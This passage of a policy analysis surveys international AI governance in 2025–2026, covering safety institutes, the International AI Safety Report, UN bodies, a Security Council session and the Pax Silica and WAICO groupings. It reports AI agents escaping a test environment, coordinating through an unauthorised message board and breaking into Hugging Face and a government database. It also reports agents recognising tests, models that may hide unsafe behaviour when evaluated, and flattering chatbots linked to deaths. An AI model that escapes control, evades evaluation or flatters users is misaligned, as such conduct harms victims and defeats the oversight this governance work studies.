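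Sharing the results is harder. The Canadian institute favours publishing as much as possible about how a test works, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Those are often the details another government would most want to see. An institute can publish its advice on scoring, but it will share a working method of attack only with governments it trusts, so the most valuable exchanges depend on wider relations between the governments.

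### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chairs it, and the British institute provides the secretariat. Independent researchers write the text. Governments and international organisations nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts. People from companies and civil society also review the drafts.

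The International AI Safety Report's writers have the final say over its content, whereas government delegates approve the main summary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports line by line. A government that backs the AI report supports the process and does not have to accept every finding, so backing it commits the government to little. No single government can block a sentence, but one that dislikes the result can withhold its name.

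An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and it does not recommend particular policies. The United States and China both nominated experts to the panel. Donald Trump had returned to office nine days before publication, so American support for that edition came largely from the Biden administration.

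Because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report to stay current, the team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The October update covered advances in models that reason step by step and the difficulty of monitoring and controlling them. The November update covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. About 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including China, Britain and the EU, but the United States did not. According to Bengio, American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The US government gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether it objected to the findings or to international assessments in general.

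China's support for the report fits its habit of endorsing general texts at the summits, since the report describes dangers without prescribing how China should respond to them.

The loss of American backing did not stop publication, and researchers working in the United States could still contribute. The greater harm may come later, if American officials feel free to ignore an assessment that their government has disowned. The report warns, for example, that future systems might hide unsafe behaviour during tests. The Network's third exercise found an early form of a related problem. In English alone, agents showed signs at least seven times of recognising that they were in a simulation. Governments will find it easier to act together on such a warning if they accept the same account of the evidence. The UN's new scientific panel may eventually offer them another account.

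### Does low visibility protect them?

Arguably, technical bodies last because few politicians notice them. Those that existed in 1914 came through the First World War unusually well, and the American decisions of February 2026 also seem to support the argument. That month the United States declined to put its name to a prominent report on AI risk and, in New Delhi, rejected global governance of AI, but it stayed in a network that was publishing advice on how to run automated tests.

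The comparison is suggestive, but the two bodies differ in subject as well as visibility. The report covers the dangers of AI, which the Trump administration thought governments had discussed too much. The Network works on measurement, which American companies can use to show customers that their products work. Washington may therefore have treated the two differently because of their subjects rather than their visibility.

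Obscurity also did little to protect the American institute, because a body few people know has few defenders when a minister wants its staff or budget for something else. The administration changed the institute's name twice and added commercial aims to its mandate, and few people outside the field would have noticed its absence from the third joint exercise.

Those budgets are modest. The US institute received $10 million in 2024. Singapore's gets about 10 million Singapore dollars a year, and Canada's has 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Japan's has employed about 23 people. Institutions with large permanent staffs have tended to survive, but the Network relies on its members' employees. Britain coordinates the Network, has helped lead every joint exercise and houses the report's secretariat, so cuts in a single British spending review could damage all of this work.

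The institutes' reliance on developers for access to unreleased models is a separate weakness. A developer can withdraw access if the findings are embarrassing or a rival refuses to take part, and an institute that fears this may criticise less freely. The main exception among the members is the EU's AI Office, which can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act and seek fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover. Because its access is based on European law, the office would keep it even if a summit failed or a company stopped cooperating.

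## The UN dialogue and scientific panel

The United Nations has 193 members, compared with ten in the network of safety institutes. Since 2024, UN members have created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to respond. They did so during a bad period for the UN itself. The United States was leaving many UN agencies, and in January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned governments that unpaid dues could soon cause the organisation's financial collapse.

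### From consensus to a recorded vote

Both bodies originated in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. Governments decided in the Compact to create a panel and a dialogue but left the details for later. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that followed, and the Assembly approved the terms in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

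No government asked for a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and China, which often negotiates alongside it. Iraq's delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core demands, above all for help building AI capacity in poorer countries.

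The United States let the AI resolution pass, although six months earlier it had refused to endorse the Paris statement, which promised the same two bodies. It could have objected, as it did at the same meeting to a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, when it demanded a recorded vote and cast the only vote against. American officials may have decided that the AI resolution's final terms were harmless.

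The United States had changed its approach by February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members. Guterres had proposed them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. This time the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, and the other 72 members not voting. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Days later the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention the UN.

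### What the two bodies may do

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets modest terms for the dialogue and scientific panel.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity, at most two of any nationality | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
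| What it produces | One report a year, plus short briefs on particular subjects | A summary by two co-chairs |
| How often it meets | As its members decide | Up to two days a year |
| Dates already fixed | Members' terms run to 11 February 2029 | Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members may describe a problem but not tell governments how to solve it. Neither body may deal with military AI, and the panel's members have interpreted this limit to cover even the misuse of chemistry and biology where it involves armed forces. The resolution doesn't give either body the right to see unreleased models or demand information from developers, so both know less about frontier systems than the British or American testing institutes.

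The co-chairs write the Dialogue's summary, so governments cannot block it and are not committed to what it says. Governments have to settle on shared wording only once, after the New York session, when its co-chairs are supposed to get them to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

### The panel's first report

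The panel first met in March 2026. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report at the start of July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

The panel's members come from 37 countries, including the United States, Israel and Iran, and they began work within weeks of the outbreak of war between those three. This is some evidence that scientific work can continue when relations between governments break down, but it is limited because the members do not represent their governments and may live and work outside their own countries.

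Much of the report concerns how few countries control the technology. The members estimated that 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. They found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. On risk, they wrote that no scientific method can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. They also linked chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

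The paper describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may have lost the chance by the time the evidence is clear. It reports that dozens of rules and codes are already in use around the world, with little evidence about which of them work.

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that this was deliberate, because advice would have politicised the evidence. The Assembly had in any case ruled out prescriptions. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs instead offered a common baseline for governments that do not develop AI themselves.

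A baseline is more useful to a ministry that has nobody to read the technical literature than to one that already knows the risks and wants to know what to demand of a supplier. The panel can also add little to the science so soon. Its members cite the International AI Safety Report and share a chair with it, so agreement between the two reports should not count as independent confirmation. The panel's advantage is political, because the Assembly appointed it and governments such as those of Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis can point to a national among its authors.

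The panel has also reacted quickly to events. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face. The panel had published a detailed account by the time the General Assembly's new session opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel's July list of planned subjects had included the environment and child safety, but not escaping agents.

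### Whether the panel is independent

On 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. Governments had raised the subject in February. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the British delegate urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence, drafting reports and handling disagreements. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian expert, who the Ukrainian delegate said had helped to manage a leading state-owned bank.

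The panel's formal protections against government influence are fairly strong. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN University employed the three people who helped draft and edit the report, but they answered to the panel on the report's content.

The panel is less protected against other interests. The Assembly barred UN employees from membership but not employees of AI companies, who only have to disclose their interests. The Secretary-General chose the candidates, and governments voted on them as a single list. The panel also depends on donors, and its secretariat says it could not have done its work without Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body.

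None of this shows that a donor or an employer changed a finding. But outsiders have little way to check, because the members affirm only a "broad consensus" and do not each endorse every point. Readers cannot tell how many members doubted a given paragraph. The American government has already said it objects to the panel, and undisclosed disagreements would give it an easy reason to dismiss the next report.

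### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN members, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, which covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights.

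The co-chairs had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

The split exists because most UN members are developing countries with no frontier developer to regulate, and many worry more about being left without AI than about what a model in California might do. That could make a safety agreement harder to reach at the UN, because governments make the decisions there. But capacity and safety overlap, since a country that trains people to test models gains some of both. The panel named the lack of such people as a reason why most states cannot inspect the systems they depend on. Developing countries might accept common tests more readily if the tests came with money and training.

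Guterres opened the meeting by warning the world not to "vibe-code" its future, a reference to programmers who let an AI model write software they barely check. He proposed a pledge on child safety and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, wanted a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

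American attendance was more than the February vote might have suggested, but the government sent an adviser to Geneva, whereas it had sent the science office's director to New Delhi. Later in July, Tanner and colleagues gathered experts to discuss the summer's meetings. Several thought the Dialogue had gone fairly well, and some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see where it would lead.

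### Why Washington objects

In February the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to a paraphrase in the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

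The US government has objected to the whole approach. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said at a summit in Washington in June 2026 that governments should approach AI through opportunity rather than restriction. At the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump compared people who fear AI to those who had warned about global warming, and promised not to stifle the technology's growth (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). He preferred to deal with companies directly, and that month he gathered executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

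The resolution does not appear to overreach, since the panel may not recommend anything, the Dialogue lasts two days, and General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind states. The better American argument is that discussion in such bodies could turn into rules. The 2024 Compact promised only a panel and a dialogue, the 2025 resolution added a search for common understandings, and by November 2026 Guterres wanted governments to use both bodies to build a framework with independent oversight. An official who feared in 2025 that rules would follow could fairly say that the Secretary-General was now asking for them.

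### The Security Council meets on frontier AI

The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose binding obligations on all members. On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech, it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, convened the meeting. Its diplomats argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking easier to obtain, and is therefore a matter of international security. Liberia's ambassador agreed, and said the Council should not wait for a collapse before preparing defences.

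The French case grew stronger the same day, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia learned of this only months after it happened, according to a headline in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Four experts and executives addressed the Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and experts to warn one another of new threats. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, suggested requiring developers to share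 full records of what their agents did. He also warned against science-fiction imagery and saw a particular danger in only a few companies or countries having powerful AI.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed proposals. He began with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then asked for ways to verify that states keep their commitments, common tests of whether a model might escape control, and a system to notify governments of serious incidents. The bioweapons ban would be the easiest to agree on, because most states have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. Verification would be much harder, because states or companies would have to let outsiders inspect their models.

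Speaking for the United States, Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. In February the American delegate had asked the UN to stick to peace and security. France had now brought AI to the UN body responsible for those issues, and the United States still refused. Its main objection must therefore be to international limits on AI, whichever part of the UN discusses them.

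China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony", meaning major powers using their lead in AI to dominate others. He called for shared governance, more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. The British foreign secretary supported transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, Russia said that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that governments should hold any dialogue by consensus, which would allow the United States or Russia to block anything it disliked.

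China sounded far more willing than the United States to work through the UN. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. But neither country joined the more than 20 mostly European leaders who called for binding safety measures on advanced AI shortly before the Assembly. China supports global governance in general terms, as it did at the summits, but avoids specific obligations. A Security Council resolution that imposed real duties would also fail if either country vetoed it.

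The executives of two leading American AI developers had just asked the UN for more international oversight than either great power would accept. Their support has limited value without Washington's, because a company cannot give foreign inspectors the legal right to enter or make its rivals accept the same tests.

### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres went further and urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted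 more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

The summit's own appeal, the Bridgetown Call to Action, put more weight on investment in poorer countries. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also said participants had called for support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Participants in Bridgetown thus raised both the governments' priority and that of the other groups in the Geneva submissions.

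The next day Guterres repeated his call in the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, and said that AI companies should be as accountable as makers of aircraft and medicines. He also wanted only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

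Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have answered Guterres publicly by early December. The American answer is easy to predict from what Kratsios had said two months earlier, but China's is less certain. China would probably welcome a UN framework and the promise of computing power for developing countries, but it did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, which supported outside evaluation of models. A testing regime with independent oversight would require more than that statement did. Guterres could get Chinese support by leaving the oversight vague, but the text would then be much like the summit declarations.

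### Mandates, money and a new Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 (The Munich Eye, *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*), so he will be gone for almost eleven of the twelve months he set for an AI risk framework. His successor may have other priorities. The Security Council recommends each Secretary-General to the General Assembly, and any permanent member can veto a candidate, which gives candidates some reason not to champion something Washington opposes.

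The two bodies also have uncertain futures. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion noted that the panel has three years, while the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but names no later meeting. The Assembly "may" decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues say the New York session will coincide with that review, but the resolution places the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Dialogue could hold its last scheduled meeting months before anyone decides whether there will be another, and, as with New START, it might end if no one acts.

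Money is the more immediate problem. The Assembly told Guterres to support both bodies "within existing resources" while it was cutting the UN's budget and staff. The preliminary report names 21 people in the panel's secretariat. Two of them handle fundraising and logistics, and nine others are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, whose employers could need them back. Even if all 21 worked full-time, the secretariat would have far fewer than the 50 permanent staff that Debre and Dijkstra associate with survival.

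The panel and the Dialogue can probably continue without American consent. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, and the 117 governments that voted for the panel's members could easily outvote the United States to renew it. This gives the UN an advantage over the summits, which need a new host each time. Interest in AI has also grown there, with speakers raising it in 128 of 194 statements in the 2026 general debate, compared with five mentions four years earlier. But a General Assembly majority cannot make an American developer report an accident, and voting for the panel's members did not commit Russia or China to report one either.

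## The American and Chinese groupings: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN Dialogue closed in Geneva, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Three weeks earlier, the United States had hosted a summit for Pax Silica, a grouping it leads on AI supply chains. Neither China nor the United States belongs to the other's institution.

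### Pax Silica

A company in California may design an AI chip that a factory in Taiwan makes with Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Chinese minerals. Trouble at any of these stages can hold up the rest. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate governments along this supply chain. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, lists seven first signatories of the non-binding Pax Silica declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

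At the launch, the State Department called Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", The Tribune reported. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of it, was blunter at the Hudson Institute, where he described a coalition built on the idea that American security depends on a technological edge. China had given American officials an example of what they feared in October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, minerals needed for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its own export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Both governments suspended these measures for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October.

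Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India joined in early 2026, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Finland, Norway, Sweden and the Philippines. Tanner and colleagues report that ten more signed at the Washington summit on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24. Five were Latin American (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina), and the others were Kazakhstan, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. ITIF counts 25 signatories by August, so one more probably joined over the summer.

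These governments had their own reasons for signing. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission presents signing as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", which usually means depending less on foreign suppliers, including American ones. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists the main criticisms of the grouping: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best placed grouping of its kind.

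Pax Silica's funding is hard to trace. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, subject to work with Congress. It then invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", a system for checking and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama's ports. One award could be worth up to $50 million, but *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) found that the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. By mid-November the outlet had been unable to confirm that the department had chosen a recipient or spent any of the $250 million, though, as it notes, a failed search of public records does not prove that no award exists.

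On 15 November ten members, the original seven plus Qatar, the UAE and India, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure that need protection from theft, hostile control or disruption, and proposed five working groups. The declaration does not name China, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it brings no immediate trade restrictions. It does call on members to enforce their existing controls more strictly.

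### The AI Opportunity statement

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity. It is a separate text, although some outlets have reported its 35 signatories as Pax Silica's members. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The UAE Embassy in Washington also mentions private research and resilient supply chains.

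Four months earlier, in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios had totally rejected global governance of AI. His government then collected 34 signatures for a common position on how states should regulate it. The signatories' promise to regulate lightly is a shared policy, and American diplomats will probably cite it if a signatory later proposes strict rules for AI developers. The United States therefore seems to object to international restrictions, and to bodies it does not control, more than to international texts in general.

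The statement is soft law, so its effect will depend on what else the United States can offer or withhold, which for most signatories includes access to chips and models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, which the American president did not attend. In July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement creating it. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. It has its headquarters in Shanghai and is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

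MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, alongside Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more states signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. None of the signatories is Western, as experts noted in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised in July. The experts also remarked on how few members were African, but about a third of the signatories are.

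Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO rests on a treaty. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement when its legislature did so in November. The organisation was not yet fully operational. China has generally avoided specific obligations on AI, and this treaty may avoid them too, because a treaty can legally bind a state to membership while requiring very little of it.

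China has publicised WAICO's aims more than its rules. The ministry's account of the agreement does not explain how members will vote, who will pay, or how many must ratify before it takes effect. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts, the voting rules let China block the most important decisions, because these need 75 percent of the votes and China holds about 26 percent. If WAICO gives each state one vote, its African and Asian members could outvote China, though they may not want to if China pays most of the budget.

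China officially argues that a few countries are keeping the benefits of AI from the rest. Xi said WAICO answered a call from the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, who attended the signing, told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes how Chinese commentators contrast an open, development-minded path through WAICO with an American one built on export controls.

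The inequality is real, but China is one of the countries it favours. The UN panel estimates that the United States and China hold nine tenths of the largest supercomputers' power, and it is unclear how much WAICO will do to change that. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That is about eight places a year for each country if they are divided equally among roughly 130 countries. Experts cited by Tanner and colleagues thought that Chinese companies had done more for these countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

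### What members agree to, and what happens to frontier models

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Started | December 2025 | Agreement signed July 2026 |
| Size | 25 signatories by August 2026, including the EU | 38 founding members by November 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | Treaty, with ratification under way |
| Main subjects | Chips, minerals, energy, infrastructure | Access to AI, technical standards, open-source software |
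| Run from | US State Department | Headquarters in Shanghai |
| Support announced | $250 million fund, subject to Congress | 5,000 training places, promised by China |
| Known duties to test frontier models or report incidents | None | None |

Pax Silica treats AI mainly as something to protect. The San Francisco Declaration would clearly cover a foreign spy stealing the weights of an American model (the numbers that make it work), but it probably would not cover the same model escaping from a test and breaking into another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July. One of the planned working groups will cover "security and resilience" and could take up such accidents, but its published description is about supply chains. Protection against theft also has some safety value, because it keeps dangerous models away from people who would remove their safeguards.

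WAICO's aims include safety. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Common standards might one day include safety tests. Support for open-source software could reduce safety, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, even if someone later finds that it helps users make a weapon.

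WAICO's modest safety role is a poor guide to how much China cares about AI safety. China has pursued work on testing through other routes. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Tanner and colleagues' experts noted that the main risk categories in the International AI Safety Report, such as misuse and malfunction, now appear in Chinese law. They disagreed about whether officials in Beijing would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of much more capable AI.

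### Chips, digital rules and access to models

Export controls have far more legal force than the summit declarations, because a company that breaks them risks fines and its managers risk prison. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, saying the chips could help China's armed forces. Chinese officials see the restrictions as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

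*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) develops the Chinese objection in more detail. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, published it, and the contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent, several Chinese state bodies and universities outside China. The paper argues that technology controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading, may weaken the countries that impose them, and leave governments less willing to cooperate on safety.

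The claim about spread is partly right. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the controls have not kept Chinese developers from building very large systems. The controls may still have slowed these developers or raised their costs. The summits offer less support for the claim about cooperation, since China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after Washington tightened the controls.

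American policy towards other buyers has changed in the same way as American tariffs. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a general rule that would have let 18 close allies buy AI chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and barred China. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and now bargains with countries individually. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, whose purchases would have been capped, made up half of the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026.

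The United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after the country supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. This is a clear case of issue linkage, with chips as the reward for help in a war. Washington has also eased its controls on China without asking for anything on safety. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, a powerful but older model, in return for a quarter of the revenue. He could have asked Beijing to accept common tests for frontier models instead, though it is unclear whether it would have agreed.

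The United States also uses trade to influence other countries' rules on technology. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. The effect on AI law is less clear. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. American officials welcomed the delay in principle, but many European companies had wanted one too.

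Access to models has also become a trade question. By July 2026 the US government had put a hold on the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Tanner and colleagues do not give the hold's terms or length, but one of them, Cameron Kerry, called it an "embargo" in the title of an earlier article. The hold is hard to reconcile with an executive order of 2 June in which Trump expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

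Their concern is reasonable, because a health ministry that builds its records system on an American model depends on a decision in Washington that it cannot appeal. The US government may have had good security reasons for the hold, but the hold weakened the main promise of Pax Silica, that partners can rely on American technology. Some companies were already switching to Chinese models, or combining them with American ones, where American models were too expensive or hard to obtain.

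### Rivals or building blocks

Critics on each side describe the other's grouping as a threat to wider cooperation. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a response in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says Pax Silica members are building an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports a similar view, that Pax Silica is a "club" whose members could use their control over parts of the chip supply chain against outsiders. China Policy describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states, but none of America's closest allies has joined. Several of Tanner and colleagues' experts feared that the two groupings together would encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

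Kazakhstan is the only clear case of a state in both groupings. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Kazakhstan has minerals that American industry wants and a long border with China, so it has more to gain than most states from staying on good terms with both countries.

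Shared members do not necessarily bring two blocs together. Czechoslovakia was a founding member of both GATT, the Western-led trade agreement of 1947, and Comecon, the Soviet economic bloc created two years later. In 1951 it and the United States suspended their GATT obligations to each other. GATT's eventual growth into the nearly universal WTO is the best precedent for the building-block argument, but Russia joined only in 2012, two decades after Comecon dissolved. Similar convergence in AI may take a long time, or may happen only if one side gives up.

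The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) offers a more hopeful comparison. The United States urged its allies to stay out when China was founding the bank in 2015, but Britain, Germany, France and Australia joined, and the bank has since financed projects with the World Bank. The AIIB had money to lend and contracts to award, whereas WAICO has yet to offer Western governments anything as tangible. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues present WAICO as a Chinese contribution to a UN-centred system, and it could become one if it trained officials or paid for testing in countries that cannot afford it.

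Pax Silica might also help to verify any future agreement to limit the training of very powerful models, which would require a way to find out who has the chips. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the UAE has proposed a platform to verify where advanced American chips are and whether their owners are using them as authorised. The Panama project would test similar ideas on cargo. But Washington wants such tools to enforce its own controls, and Beijing distrusts them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. China would therefore probably insist on a system it had helped to design.

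The two groupings have little universal governance to replace, because the UN bodies and summit declarations impose almost no duties on developers of frontier models. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO prevents governments from adding such duties. Even if every EU country counts as part of Pax Silica, more than 100 UN members belong to neither grouping. So far the two have mostly added new activities in supply chains and training.

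Incompatible standards are a more realistic danger. The experts Tanner and colleagues consulted thought the United States and China might set different standards for AI agents. If WAICO members then adopted Chinese methods for testing agents and Pax Silica members adopted American ones, a warning from one group might mean little to the other. The safety institutes had trouble comparing scores on school mathematics even when they were cooperating and testing the same model.

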